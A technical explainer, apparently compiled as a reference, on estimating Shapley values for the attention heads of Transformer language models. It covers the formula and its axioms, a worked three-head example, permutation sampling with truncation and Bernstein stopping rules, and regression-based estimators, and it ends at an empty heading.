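# Shapley values of attention heads in Transformer language models: estimation, stability and use in probing

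## What is the Shapley value of an attention head?

The Shapley value of an attention head measures how much that head adds to a Transformer language model's performance on a task. Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Each one contains many small parts called attention heads, and the models that feature most in this research have 144. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the heads are the players and test accuracy is the payoff, so every head gets a share, which can be negative. Researchers have used these shares to choose heads to delete from a model and to find out which heads matter for a particular skill, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

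### The head and the layer around it

A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers then revise those vectors in sequence. Some Transformers process text only from left to right, while encoders process the whole input at once, in both directions. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders for English, and XLM-R is an encoder for many languages. The base version of each has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in total.

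The attention heads move information between tokens. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) gives the calculation in a compact form. A head turns the vector of each token $i$ into three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, converts the matches into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

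$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} \exp(q_i^\top k_t)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij} v_j$$

Most versions also divide each match by a constant that depends on the size of the vectors. In "the dogs near the house bark", a head might put most of the weight for "bark" on "dogs", and the vector for "bark" would then carry some information about a plural subject. Heads are the only components of a Transformer with access to several words at once, according to *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022).

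The heads of one layer run in parallel. An output projection matrix maps each head's output back to the full width of the token vector, and the layer adds the results together. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) write the layer as this sum in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. This is equivalent to the more common description, in which the layer concatenates the outputs and applies one large matrix. A residual connection then adds the layer's input to the sum, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

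BERT first learned from a corpus of books and English Wikipedia, largely by filling in masked words. Researchers then fine-tune it for a particular task by continuing the training on labelled examples. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) briefly describes how this works for classification. A special token at the start of the input serves as a summary of the whole text, and the classifier reads that token's final vector, which affects what the Shapley value divides.

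Probing means looking for knowledge inside a model, typically by training a small classifier on the model's internal vectors to see whether it can recover a property such as whether a noun is singular or plural. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) distinguish extrinsic probing, which tests whether a model encodes some information, from intrinsic probing, which tries to reveal how the model arranges it. Scoring every head is a tool for intrinsic probing. Fekete and Bjerva introduced the name "Shapley Head Value" (SHV) for this score.

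### Heads as players

Held and Yang (2023), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, treated a Transformer performing a task as a game between its attention heads. To take a head out of play they used a device from Michel and colleagues, a gate $G_h$ on each head, with the value 1 or 0:

$$\text{MHAtt}(x, q) = \sum_{h=1}^{N_h} G_h \, \text{Att}_h(x, q)$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of heads in the layer and $\text{Att}_h$ is the output of head $h$ after its projection. The layer sums these outputs, so setting one gate to 0 removes that head's term and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged. It is debatable whether a zero fairly represents an absent head. Removing a term also changes the input to later layers. The model is not retrained between gate settings.

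A coalition is the set of heads whose gates are at 1. The game also needs a characteristic function, a rule that gives each coalition a value. Held and Yang took the model's score on the task with coalition $A$ switched on, and subtracted the score with every head switched off:

$$V(A) = M(A) - M(\emptyset)$$

In their experiments, $M$ was accuracy on 512 examples in one language, and the model was XLM-R fine-tuned only on English data. Subtracting $M(\emptyset)$ gives the empty coalition a value of zero, as the theory requires. This doesn't affect any head's score, because the scores depend only on differences such as $V(A \cup h) - V(A)$, in which $M(\emptyset)$ cancels.

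The Shapley values of all 144 heads add up to the full model's accuracy minus its accuracy with every gate at 0. With every gate at 0, the feed-forward networks, the residual connections and the original token vectors remain, but no token can receive information about any other. A classifier that reads only the special first token therefore receives the same vector for every input and always gives the same answer. On a task with three equally common labels, its accuracy is one third. Held and Yang's model reached 84.1% in English on XNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If the labels are balanced, the heads share roughly 51 percentage points, an average of about 0.35 points each.

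In part-of-speech tagging, by contrast, the model labels each word from that word's own vector, and many words have the same label wherever they occur, so a tagger without any heads can label many words correctly. The Shapley values then divide among the heads only the accuracy that context adds, which may be much less than the tagger's reported accuracy.

The feed-forward networks and token embeddings are not players, so they stay on in every coalition. Michel and colleagues reported that attention layers contain roughly a third of all parameters in the two models they studied, so the game holds most of the network fixed. A head's score also includes the effects its output has through later feed-forward networks, but those networks get no score of their own. Held and Yang ran into this limit in part-of-speech tagging, where they found no head with a negative value for 7 of 13 languages.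 They guessed that any interference between languages might occur largely in the feed-forward layers, which they had not studied.

### The formula

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. He wanted to work out in advance what taking part in a game is worth to each player, and he assumed that the characteristic function describes the game adequately.

The easiest way into the formula is to imagine switching the heads on one at a time. Start with every gate at 0 and open the gates in some order. Each time a head joins, record how much $V$ changes. That change is the head's marginal contribution to the coalition it found on arrival. Then repeat the walk for every possible order, and average. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, write this as

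$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[ V(P_R(h) \cup \{h\}) - V(P_R(h)) \big]$$

where $n$ is the number of heads, $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders, and $P_R(h)$ is the set of heads that come before $h$ in order $R$.

Many orders put the same heads in front of $h$, so one can also collect them and sum over coalitions:

$$\varphi_h = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{h\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ V(S \cup \{h\}) - V(S) \big]$$

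$N$ is the set of all heads and $|S|$ is the number of heads in coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orderings in which exactly the heads in $S$ come before $h$. There are $|S|!$ ways to order the heads before $h$ and $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways to order the heads after it.

In a random order, $h$ is equally likely to land in any position, so each coalition size gets the same total weight. In a model with 144 heads, what the head adds when all the others are present gets a weight of only 1/144. The other 143/144 goes to what it adds when at least one other head is missing, including 1/144 for the case where all of them are. A head's Shapley value therefore depends mostly on its effect in incomplete models that nobody would use, and only a little on its effect in the intact one.

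Held and Yang write the score as an average of $V(A \cup h) - V(A)$ over "permutations of other gates", and Fekete and Bjerva copy this form. For the average to be the Shapley value, $A$ must be the set of heads that precede $h$ in a permutation. If a reader instead takes $A$ to range over every on/off setting of the other gates, each counted once, the average is the Banzhaf value. The two values differ in the example below.

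Either form of the Shapley formula requires $V$ for every coalition. With 144 heads there are $2^{144}$ coalitions, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders.

### Why this average and no other

Shapley derived the formula by writing down conditions that a fair division ought to meet and proving that only one rule meets them all. Modern accounts list four conditions.

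Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole. For heads, the 144 values sum to the accuracy of the full model minus its accuracy with no heads. If heads are added one at a time, in any order, the changes in accuracy sum to this difference, so the averages of those changes over many orders do too.

Under symmetry, two heads that make the same difference to every coalition's accuracy get the same value, even if one is in layer 2 and the other in layer 11.

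The null player condition gives a value of zero to a head that never changes the score, whatever other heads are on. A head can also have a value of zero if it raises the score of some coalitions and lowers the score of others, and these effects cancel in the weighted average.

Additivity means that if one game's payoff is the sum of the payoffs of two other games with the same players, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the other two. Accuracy on 512 examples is the average of 512 right-or-wrong results, so a head's value on the whole test is the average of its values on the single examples. Likewise, if a researcher pools equal numbers of English and Swahili sentences, a head's pooled value is the mean of its English and Swahili values. A head with a value of +0.02 in one language and −0.02 in the other will then have a pooled value of 0 and look useless.

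Shapley originally needed only three axioms, which Sobolev lists in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. The efficiency axiom in this list also implies the null player condition. It applies to any coalition $T$ such that $V(S) = V(S \cap T)$ for every $S$, and it requires the values assigned to the members of $T$ to sum to $V(T)$. Taking $T$ to be all the heads gives the modern efficiency condition. If a head $i$ is outside such a $T$, then $T \cup \{i\}$ also meets the requirement and is worth the same as $T$, so $i$ must be assigned zero, as the null player condition requires.

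Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the value of a single game even if they are imposed only on its subgames and on the sums and differences of those subgames. This largely answers the objection that a researcher with one model and one test has no reason to care how a rule behaves across all conceivable games. For heads, a subgame is the same test with some of the gates stuck at 0, which a researcher does care about. Additivity is still the least obviously fair of the four axioms, and none of them helps decide whether accuracy was the right thing to divide.

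### A game with three heads

Take a model with only three heads, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a yes/no task on which the model scores 0.50 with all heads off. Heads $a$ and $b$ do the same job. Either one lifts accuracy to 0.70, and having both is no better than having one. Head $c$ achieves nothing alone, and costs 0.04 when it runs alongside a useful head. After subtracting 0.50 the characteristic function is:

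- $V(a) = V(b) = V(ab) = 0.20$
- $V(c) = 0$
- $V(ac) = V(bc) = V(abc) = 0.16$

Three heads can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | $a$ adds | $b$ adds | $c$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.20 | 0 | −0.04 |
| a, c, b | 0.20 | 0 | −0.04 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| c, a, b | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| Sum divided by 6 | 0.093 | 0.093 | −0.027 |

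In the second row, for instance, $a$ joins first and raises the value from 0 to 0.20. Head $c$ joins next and lowers it to 0.16. Head $b$ joins last and adds nothing, because the heads already present do the same job. Every row sums to 0.16, so the three averages also sum to 0.16 (0.159 with the rounded figures).

The coalition form leads to the same place. With three heads, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Head $a$ adds 0.20 to the empty coalition, nothing to $b$, 0.16 to $c$ and nothing to $b$ and $c$ together:

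$$\varphi_a = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.16) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) = 0.093$$

A plain average over the four coalitions would have given $a$ and $b$ 0.09 each and $c$ −0.03. These values add up to 0.15, which is 0.01 less than the accuracy to be divided among the heads.

Heads $a$ and $b$ get equal credit, as symmetry demands, and neither gets zero. Yet deleting either one from the full model does not lower accuracy, because the other takes over. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use a pair like this to show what the Shapley value captures and single deletions miss. Deleting head $c$ from the full model raises accuracy by 0.04, but its Shapley value is only −0.027, because the average includes the two orders in which it is added first and does not lower accuracy. The Shapley value is a head's share of the total and does not predict how accuracy will change when the head is removed.

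### Reading the sign

A head's Shapley value is positive if the head raises the score on average, over all the coalitions it might join, and negative if it lowers the score. Held and Yang wanted this measure because it separates helpful, unimportant and harmful heads, and they were looking for heads that help with some languages and interfere with others.

In their XLM-R model, the fifth head in layer six had a positive Shapley value for Swahili and strongly negative values for all 14 other languages, on translations of the same sentences. A head's value therefore depends on the fine-tuned model, the task and the set of test examples, and changing any of these can flip its sign.

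A negative Shapley value does not guarantee that removing a head will improve performance, although Held and Yang also write that it soundly marks such heads. Suppose a model has two heads, $g$ and $h$, with $V(g) = 0.10$, $V(h) = -0.10$ and $V(gh) = 0.12$. Head $h$ lowers performance by itself but raises it slightly when $g$ is present. Its marginal contributions are −0.10 and +0.02, so its Shapley value is −0.04, yet deleting it from the full model loses 0.02. Finding out how often real heads behave like this requires deleting them and measuring the effect.

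Values near zero are the hardest to interpret, because a head can get one by playing no significant role, by having good and bad effects that cancel, or by having many duplicates. Such values are common. Held and Yang report many heads with low values and take this as a sign that those heads play no significant role, which will often be right. But if twenty heads could each do the job of $a$ and $b$ above, and $c$ were not there, each would get 0.20/20, or 0.01. Each would look negligible, even though deleting all twenty would destroy everything the heads achieve.

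### Other Shapley values for the same models

The phrase "Shapley values for Transformers" more often refers to scores for the words of an input than to scores for attention heads. The best-known method for scoring words is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and Eggen and colleagues mention an adaptation to Transformers called TransSHAP. In these methods, the players are the input tokens, the payoff is the model's output for one text, and all the heads stay on. They might show, for example, that "dreadful" pushed a film review towards a negative label. Head scores are instead calculated by removing heads while keeping the texts whole, and the payoff is usually accuracy over hundreds of examples. They therefore describe a model's behaviour on a task and cannot explain why any given review got its label.

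A Shapley game can use attention even when its players are words rather than heads. In the game defined by Eggen and colleagues, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of the attention they receive from the special first token, weighted by gradients and averaged over all layers and heads. Each token therefore adds the same amount whichever coalition it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value. Because the game averages over heads, it can't assign credit to individual heads.

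The title of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's paper can cause the same confusion, because their result concerns token positions rather than heads. Attention flow treats a model's attention weights as capacities and computes how much can flow through the network. They prove that these flows are Shapley values when the players are token positions within a single layer and the payoff is the total flow. Positions in one layer do not feed into each other, so blocking one removes only its own outflow. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, and so is the average. The argument fails for players from different layers, because blocking an early position changes what reaches the later ones. Heads are spread over twelve layers and affect each other in the same way. The payoff differs too, because total flow, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge, reflects a model's confidence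 and is unrelated to whether its prediction is correct. They also prove that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values in any game where one player receives more attention than another. A head's Shapley value therefore cannot be read off its attention pattern, and researchers have to measure it by switching heads on and off.

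## How are the values estimated when there are 144 heads?

Measuring the accuracy of all $2^{144}$ coalitions of heads would take about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years at a billion measurements a second. But a Shapley value is an average, so it can be estimated from a random sample. The remaining choices are how large the sample should be and which shortcuts are safe.

### Permutation sampling

The standard method comes from Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*. The software library shapiq offers it under the name permutation sampling and also calls it ApproShapley. Applied to heads, it works like this:

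1. Draw a random order of the 144 heads, with every order equally likely.
2. Close all the gates. The value of this empty coalition is 0.
3. Open the gate of the next head in the order and measure $V$ on the test examples.
4. Subtract the previous value of $V$ and record the difference as one sample for that head.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the gates are open.
6. Return to step 1 with a new order, and continue until there are $t$ orders.
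7. Average the $t$ samples of each head.

One order takes 144 evaluations of $V$ and gives every head one sample, so 100 orders take 14,400 evaluations. If each evaluation uses 512 test examples, the model processes about 7.4 million examples in total. That is a lot of computation, but it grows in proportion to the number of heads, whereas the computation for exact values doubles with every head added.

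The estimate is unbiased, because the Shapley value is by definition the mean of a head's marginal contributions over all orders. If a head's marginal contributions have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of its estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.02, or two percentage points of accuracy. After 100 orders, the standard error is 0.002. The average head in Held and Yang's English model had a Shapley value of only about 0.0035, so the values of many heads would still be hard to distinguish from each other or from zero. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

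A correct total does not show that the individual estimates are accurate, because the changes have the same sum in every order. The total is correct after a single order, when the individual estimates may still be badly wrong. The standard error covers only the variation from the choice of orders. It leaves out the error from using a sample of 512 examples, which drawing more orders does not reduce.

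### Two shortcuts from image models

Held and Yang found that plain sampling took a lot of computation and gave no clear sign of when to stop. They borrowed two shortcuts from *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), which scored the filters of two image classifiers. A filter is a unit that responds to some pattern in an image, and Inception-v3, the larger classifier, has 17,216 of them.

For each random order, Ghorbani and Zou started with the full network and removed one filter at a time. This works as well as adding filters one at a time, because the reverse of a random order is also random. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to ruin Inception-v3's performance, and further removals hardly mattered, so they stopped each pass once accuracy fell below a threshold. This truncation made the calculation about ten times faster.

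The other shortcut is to stop sampling some filters earlier than others. Ghorbani and Zou wanted only the 100 most valuable filters, so they tracked a confidence interval for each filter and continued sampling only those whose interval still contained the 100th-largest value. On SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, this multi-armed bandit method needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

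Held and Yang changed both shortcuts. They truncate by the number of heads instead of by accuracy, and stop sampling a head when the sign of its Shapley value is clear instead of when its place in a top 100 is clear. Fekete and Bjerva later used the same truncation and stopping rule, with the same settings, on BERT and RoBERTa.

### What truncation leaves out

Held and Yang end a walk when fewer than half the heads remain. Using a fixed fraction meant they did not have to choose an accuracy threshold for each dataset. They acknowledge that this cutoff biases the estimates towards a head's effect when most of the network is present.

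The bias is large. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so a cut at 50% discards half of the weight. In the three-head game above, the rule keeps only removals from the full set. The two heads that duplicate each other then score 0 instead of 0.093, and the third scores −0.04 instead of −0.027.

With 144 heads the loss is only partial, but it grows quickly with the number of duplicates. Suppose $k$ heads do the same job, so that accuracy rises by a fixed amount when the first of them joins and the others add nothing. Each has a Shapley value of $1/k$ of that amount. If the average covers only coalitions with at least half the heads, each gets roughly

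$$\frac{1}{k \, 2^{k-1}}$$

of the amount instead. A pair of duplicates keeps half of its proper credit, and a group of five keeps a sixteenth. Truncation therefore moves the score towards the leave-one-out score, which is the loss in accuracy when one head goes and all the others stay. Sharing credit among duplicates was one of the main reasons to prefer the Shapley value in the first place.

The estimates also depend on the value recorded for heads that a truncated walk never reaches. Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm carries the last accuracy forward, so each unreached filter gets a sample of zero. That is reasonable if the network already no longer works. Parvez and Chang (2021), in *Evaluating the Values of Sources in Transfer Learning*, also record zeros, but they truncate at the opposite end. Their players are sets of training data, and they stop adding data once accuracy is close to that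 achieved with all the data.

Held and Yang write that truncation "stops sampling" the rest of the order, which suggests that they leave the unreached heads out of the average rather than counting them as zeros, though the wording is ambiguous. Counting them as zeros makes the scores about half as large but, with enough samples, doesn't change their signs or ranking. The sizes of scores from two implementations are therefore comparable only if both treat unreached heads the same way.

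Under either choice, the scores no longer add up to the whole. With zeros, they sum to the full model's accuracy minus the average accuracy of a model with a random half of its heads. The more these half-sized models outperform a model without heads, the more of the heads' total contribution truncation discards. A few dozen evaluations would be enough to estimate this loss.

Stopping walks early also saves less computation than it seems to. Cutting walks in half halves the evaluations per order, but it also halves the number of heads that get a measured sample. If unreached heads are left out of the average, each sample takes as many evaluations as before. Ghorbani and Zou saved much more because their networks stopped working early in each walk, and they counted the remaining contributions as samples of zero without measuring them.

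### When to stop sampling a head

The stopping rule uses an empirical Bernstein bound, a type of confidence interval that narrows when the observed samples vary little. Held and Yang cite Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, for the idea and take their formula from Mnih and colleagues (2008). After $t$ samples with mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the true mean $\mu$ satisfies

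$$|\mu - \hat\mu| \le \sigma_t\sqrt{2L/t} + 3RL/t, \qquad L = \ln(3/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $R$ is the width of the range in which a sample can fall. Sampling stops for a head when the right-hand side drops below $|\hat\mu|$, because zero is then outside the interval and the sign is settled. Held and Yang set $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

With these settings $L$ is 3.40, and the bound becomes $2.61\,\sigma_t/\sqrt{t} + 10.2/t$. If $\sigma_t$ is again 0.02, the bound for a head with a Shapley value of 0.05 falls to that value after about 220 samples. At that point the first term is 0.0035 and the second is 0.046, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the second term, which depends on the range of possible sample values rather than their observed spread. For a head with a value of 0.005, the bound takes about 2,570 samples to fall to that value. An ordinary 90%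 interval based on the standard error would reach the same half-width after about 44.

Heads with values close to zero need the most samples. A head worth 0.001 needs about 17,000, and a head worth exactly zero will usually never satisfy the stopping rule. Since many heads are close to zero, any real run also needs a limit on the number of orders.

A head whose estimate has settled must still join the coalition in its turn, so stopping its estimation saves evaluations only when it is next to other settled heads in the order. Those heads can join in one step, with no evaluation between them. An unsettled head among settled ones needs two evaluations, one before it joins and one after. If a tenth of the heads remain unsettled, an order still takes about 19% of the original evaluations.

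The stopping rule changed between versions of the paper. In the 2022 preprint, Held and Yang stop sampling a head when the lower end of its interval is above zero. Harmful heads therefore continue to be sampled, and if even one head's true value is negative, the rule will almost never end the run by itself. In the 2023 version, they stop sampling a head when its interval is entirely above or entirely below zero. Both versions report the same accuracies and numbers of pruned heads, so it is unclear which rule produced the results.

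### How much confidence the rule gives

The guarantee as stated needs $R = 2$, because the samples are differences between two accuracies, which can in principle run from −1 to 1. Held and Yang use $R = 1$ on the grounds that the worst possible accuracy is zero, but that gives the range of a single accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou also use $R = 1$, although their stated assumption, that removing a filter changes accuracy by no more than 100% in either direction, gives a width of 2.

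The inequality applies to one head at a number of samples fixed in advance. With 144 heads and $\delta = 0.1$, it allows an average of 14 intervals to miss the true value. That is more than the four to nine heads that Held and Yang pruned per language on XNLI, so the guarantee doesn't cover such a set as a whole. Dividing $\delta$ by 144 would reduce the chance of any miss to at most 10%.

| Settings, with $\sigma_t = 0.02$ | Samples for a head worth 0.05 | Samples for a head worth 0.005 |
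|---|---|---|
| $R = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ (as published) | 220 | 2,570 |
| $R = 2$, $\delta = 0.1$ | 430 | 4,800 |
| $R = 1$, $\delta = 0.1/144$ | 540 | 6,320 |
| $R = 2$, $\delta = 0.1/144$ | 1,060 | 11,820 |

None of these figures accounts for repeated checking. The algorithm checks the interval after every sample and stops the first time it excludes zero, so it has many chances to stop early because of an unlucky run of samples. One remedy is to use a smaller $\delta$ at each check, so that the values of $\delta$ sum to at most 0.1 however long the run lasts. Setting $\delta$ to $0.1/(t(t+1))$ at check $t$ does this, and it raises the number of samples needed for the head with a value of 0.005 from the published 2,570 to about 17,300.

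These faults probably do little harm to the signs, because the range term is so conservative. After 2,570 samples, the head worth 0.005 has a standard error of 0.0004, so its estimate is more than 12 standard errors from zero. Ghorbani and Zou also concluded that the bounds were pessimistic, because their fast and slow estimates matched closely. Held and Yang found the same negative heads in three separate runs. However, the rule establishes the sign of the truncated average, which can differ from the sign of the Shapley value.

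The rule also does not guarantee that the scores or their ranking are accurate. Sampling stops for two heads worth 0.050 and 0.052 as soon as each is clearly positive, even if it is still unclear which is higher. This matters for Fekete and Bjerva because they group grammatical constructions by the similarity of their 144 scores, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their signs. They also computed $V$ on 100 sentence pairs per construction, so every marginal contribution is a multiple of 0.01.

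### What it costs

Held and Yang report that their accelerated Shapley estimate took about $3.27 \times 10^{16}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) and several days on a single graphics processor. That is about 98 times as much computation as the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, which measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each gate and took about $3.33 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs.

The reported FLOP count is hard to reconcile with the stopping rule. The layers of XLM-R base contain about 85 million weights, and a forward pass uses roughly two operations per weight for each token. If a sentence pair has about 40 tokens, one evaluation on 512 pairs takes about $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations. The reported total then allows about 9,400 evaluations, or 65 samples per head. But with $R = 1$, the range term after 65 samples is still 0.157, so the rule could not determine the sign of any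 value smaller than 15 percentage points in magnitude. For a head with the average value of 0.35 points, the rule would need more than 3,800 samples. A limit on the number of samples, a different scale for accuracy, or a FLOP count that covers only part of the run could explain the discrepancy. This calculation is rough, but a different average sentence length would not explain a discrepancy this large.

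To save time, Held and Yang suggest using the gradient score to find the heads the model is sensitive to, then estimating Shapley values only for those heads to learn whether each one helps or harms. They accept that this may miss some harmful heads.

Ghorbani and Zou also saved computation by measuring accuracy on a fresh random batch of 128 images for each order, instead of on all 25,000 available images. The estimate stays unbiased because Shapley values are additive. This method would carry over easily to heads, where using 64 examples per order instead of 512 would cut the computation per order by a factor of eight. Each sample would be noisier, but the same amount of computation would allow eight times as many samples.

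### Getting more from each evaluation

A simple improvement is to use every random order twice, once forwards and once backwards. A head that joins early in one direction joins late in the other, so an unusually large contribution in one tends to go with a small one in the other. In the three-head game, head $a$'s contribution in a single order ranges from 0 to 0.20, but its average over an order and its reverse is always between 0.08 and 0.10. The standard error is about a seventh of what two independent orders would give, though the reduction will rarely be this large for real heads.

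Walking an order backwards measures the complement of every coalition in the forward walk, meaning the coalition of all the heads that were off. Statisticians call this paired or antithetic sampling. It lowers the variance because the value of a coalition and the value of its complement are negatively correlated, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) explains. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found a deeper reason. They split $V$ into two parts:

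$$V_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{V(S) - V(S^c)}{2}, \qquad V_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{V(S) + V(S^c)}{2}$$

$S^c$ is the complement of $S$. They prove that the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The part of the value that is the same for a coalition and its complement has no effect on the Shapley values, and pairing the two coalitions removes it from the estimate.

Researchers have to choose between paired sampling and Held and Yang's truncation at 50%. If a coalition has more than half the heads, its complement has fewer than half, so the cut-off removes one member of nearly every pair.

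Another option is stratified sampling, which divides a head's possible marginal contributions into groups, for example by coalition size, and takes more samples from the groups that vary most. *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (Castro, Gómez and colleagues, 2017) reports gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. If heads really do add almost nothing to small coalitions, a few samples would be enough to show this, and the method would take few more from those coalitions while still giving them their proper weight in the average. This would save computation, as truncation was meant to, without changing the quantity being estimated. However, 144 heads and 144 coalition sizes make 20,736 groups, so the groups would have to be coarser.

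Regression makes a larger change. In permutation sampling, one evaluation of $V$ helps to estimate at most two heads, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. KernelSHAP, the best-known regression method, uses each evaluation for all of them. It draws random coalitions, measures their accuracies, and fits a set of head scores whose sums match those accuracies as closely as possible:

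$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{S} \mu(S) \Big( V(S) - \sum_{h \in S} \varphi_h \Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \binom{n-2}{|S|-1}^{-1}$$

The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions, and the scores must add up to the value of the full model. If the fit used every coalition, the scores would be exactly the Shapley values. In practice, it uses a sample of coalitions and corrects each coalition's weight for how likely it was to be drawn.

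Much of the recent work concerns which coalitions to draw. The original KernelSHAP draws them in proportion to $\mu(S)$, which strongly favours very small and very large ones. With 144 heads, about 18% of the draws have exactly one head on or exactly one head off. There are only 288 such coalitions, so each would appear about nine times in a run of 14,400 evaluations. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) proposes a method that avoids these repeats and also estimates variance. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which makes every coalition size equally likely. Its error was 50% lower than KernelSHAP's on average, with the largest gains when there were many players relative to the number of evaluations.

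Pairing also helps regression. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that it improves KernelSHAP. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, show that the improvement is so large because paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same answer as a model that also includes a term for every pair of players. For 144 heads, pairing avoids the need to fit 10,296 extra terms. This is promising for heads because duplication between two heads is a pairwise interaction.

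The 2026 paper on the odd part of $V$ also introduced an estimator, OddSHAP, and compared it with others at about 100 evaluations per player. For 144 heads, that budget would be 14,400 evaluations, the same as permutation sampling with 100 orders. The figures below are mean squared errors on the three datasets with the most players in that comparison, leaving out a second dataset with 60 players. Each dataset has its own units, so the errors can only be compared within a column.

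| Estimator | IL60 (60 players) | NHANES (79 players) | Crime (101 players) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00013 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000026 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.0000097 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0000016 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the sampled coalitions and then corrects for their errors. OddSHAP uses trees to find the important interactions and fits only the odd part of $V$. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so on the Crime data permutation sampling would need about 20 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP, and three to four times as many to match Leverage SHAP.

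The players in these tests were features of the input, so the gains for attention heads could be smaller. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) claims only that regression is more efficient for "well-conditioned value functions". Regression did much worse than permutation sampling in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026), where the players are training examples and the task is to find the ones with corrupted target values. The exact Shapley values had a median score of 0.963, where 0.5 is chance. Permutation sampling scored 0.962, and KernelSHAP, given the same time, scored 0.655.

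That result depends partly on the type of model. KernelSHAP got a single value from each set of examples, while Owen sampling, which did even better, got the marginal contribution of every example from the same set. A Transformer doesn't allow this, because each new coalition of heads needs its own pass over the test data. This favours methods that use every evaluation for all 144 heads. Paired Leverage SHAP is probably the easiest of them to try, since it needs only a list of random gate settings, their accuracies and one weighted regression.

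## How much do sampling size and random seeds change the ranking?

Estimating the same Shapley values with new random permutations changes the ranking of heads slightly. In *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) found rank correlations of at least 0.96 between such runs on BERT. Training the encoder's weights or switching to another dataset changed the ranking far more.

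### Four sources of variation

A ranking of heads can change with the sampled permutations, the test examples, the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed. Sampling more permutations reduces only the first source of variation.

Estimating a model's Shapley values from a finite sample of permutations and examples introduces a slight error. Changing the training seed instead produces a different model with its own Shapley values, so if a head ranks third in one model and sixtieth in the other, both rankings may be correct.

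When all runs start from the same pretrained model, and the sources of variation are independent, the variance of a head's estimated score is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\hat\varphi_h) \approx \frac{\sigma_h^2}{t} + \frac{s_h^2}{N} + \tau_h^2$$

Here $t$ is the sampling size, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's marginal contributions across permutations. $N$ is the evaluation-set size, and $s_h$ is how much the head's Shapley value varies between examples. The term $s_h^2/N$ follows from additivity, since a head's value on a test is the mean of its values on the examples. $\tau_h$ is how much the head's true value varies between fine-tuning seeds. Increasing $t$ shrinks only $\sigma_h^2/t$ toward zero. There is no term for the pretraining seed, because a head in one pretrained model has no fixed counterpart in another.

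Extra permutations can also reduce the error from sampling examples if each permutation uses a fresh batch, as in Ghorbani and Zou's work on image filters. Parvez and Chang similarly value training corpora by training on a fresh sample of each corpus in every new combination, so a long run covers much more of the data than any single evaluation.

### How often two heads swap places

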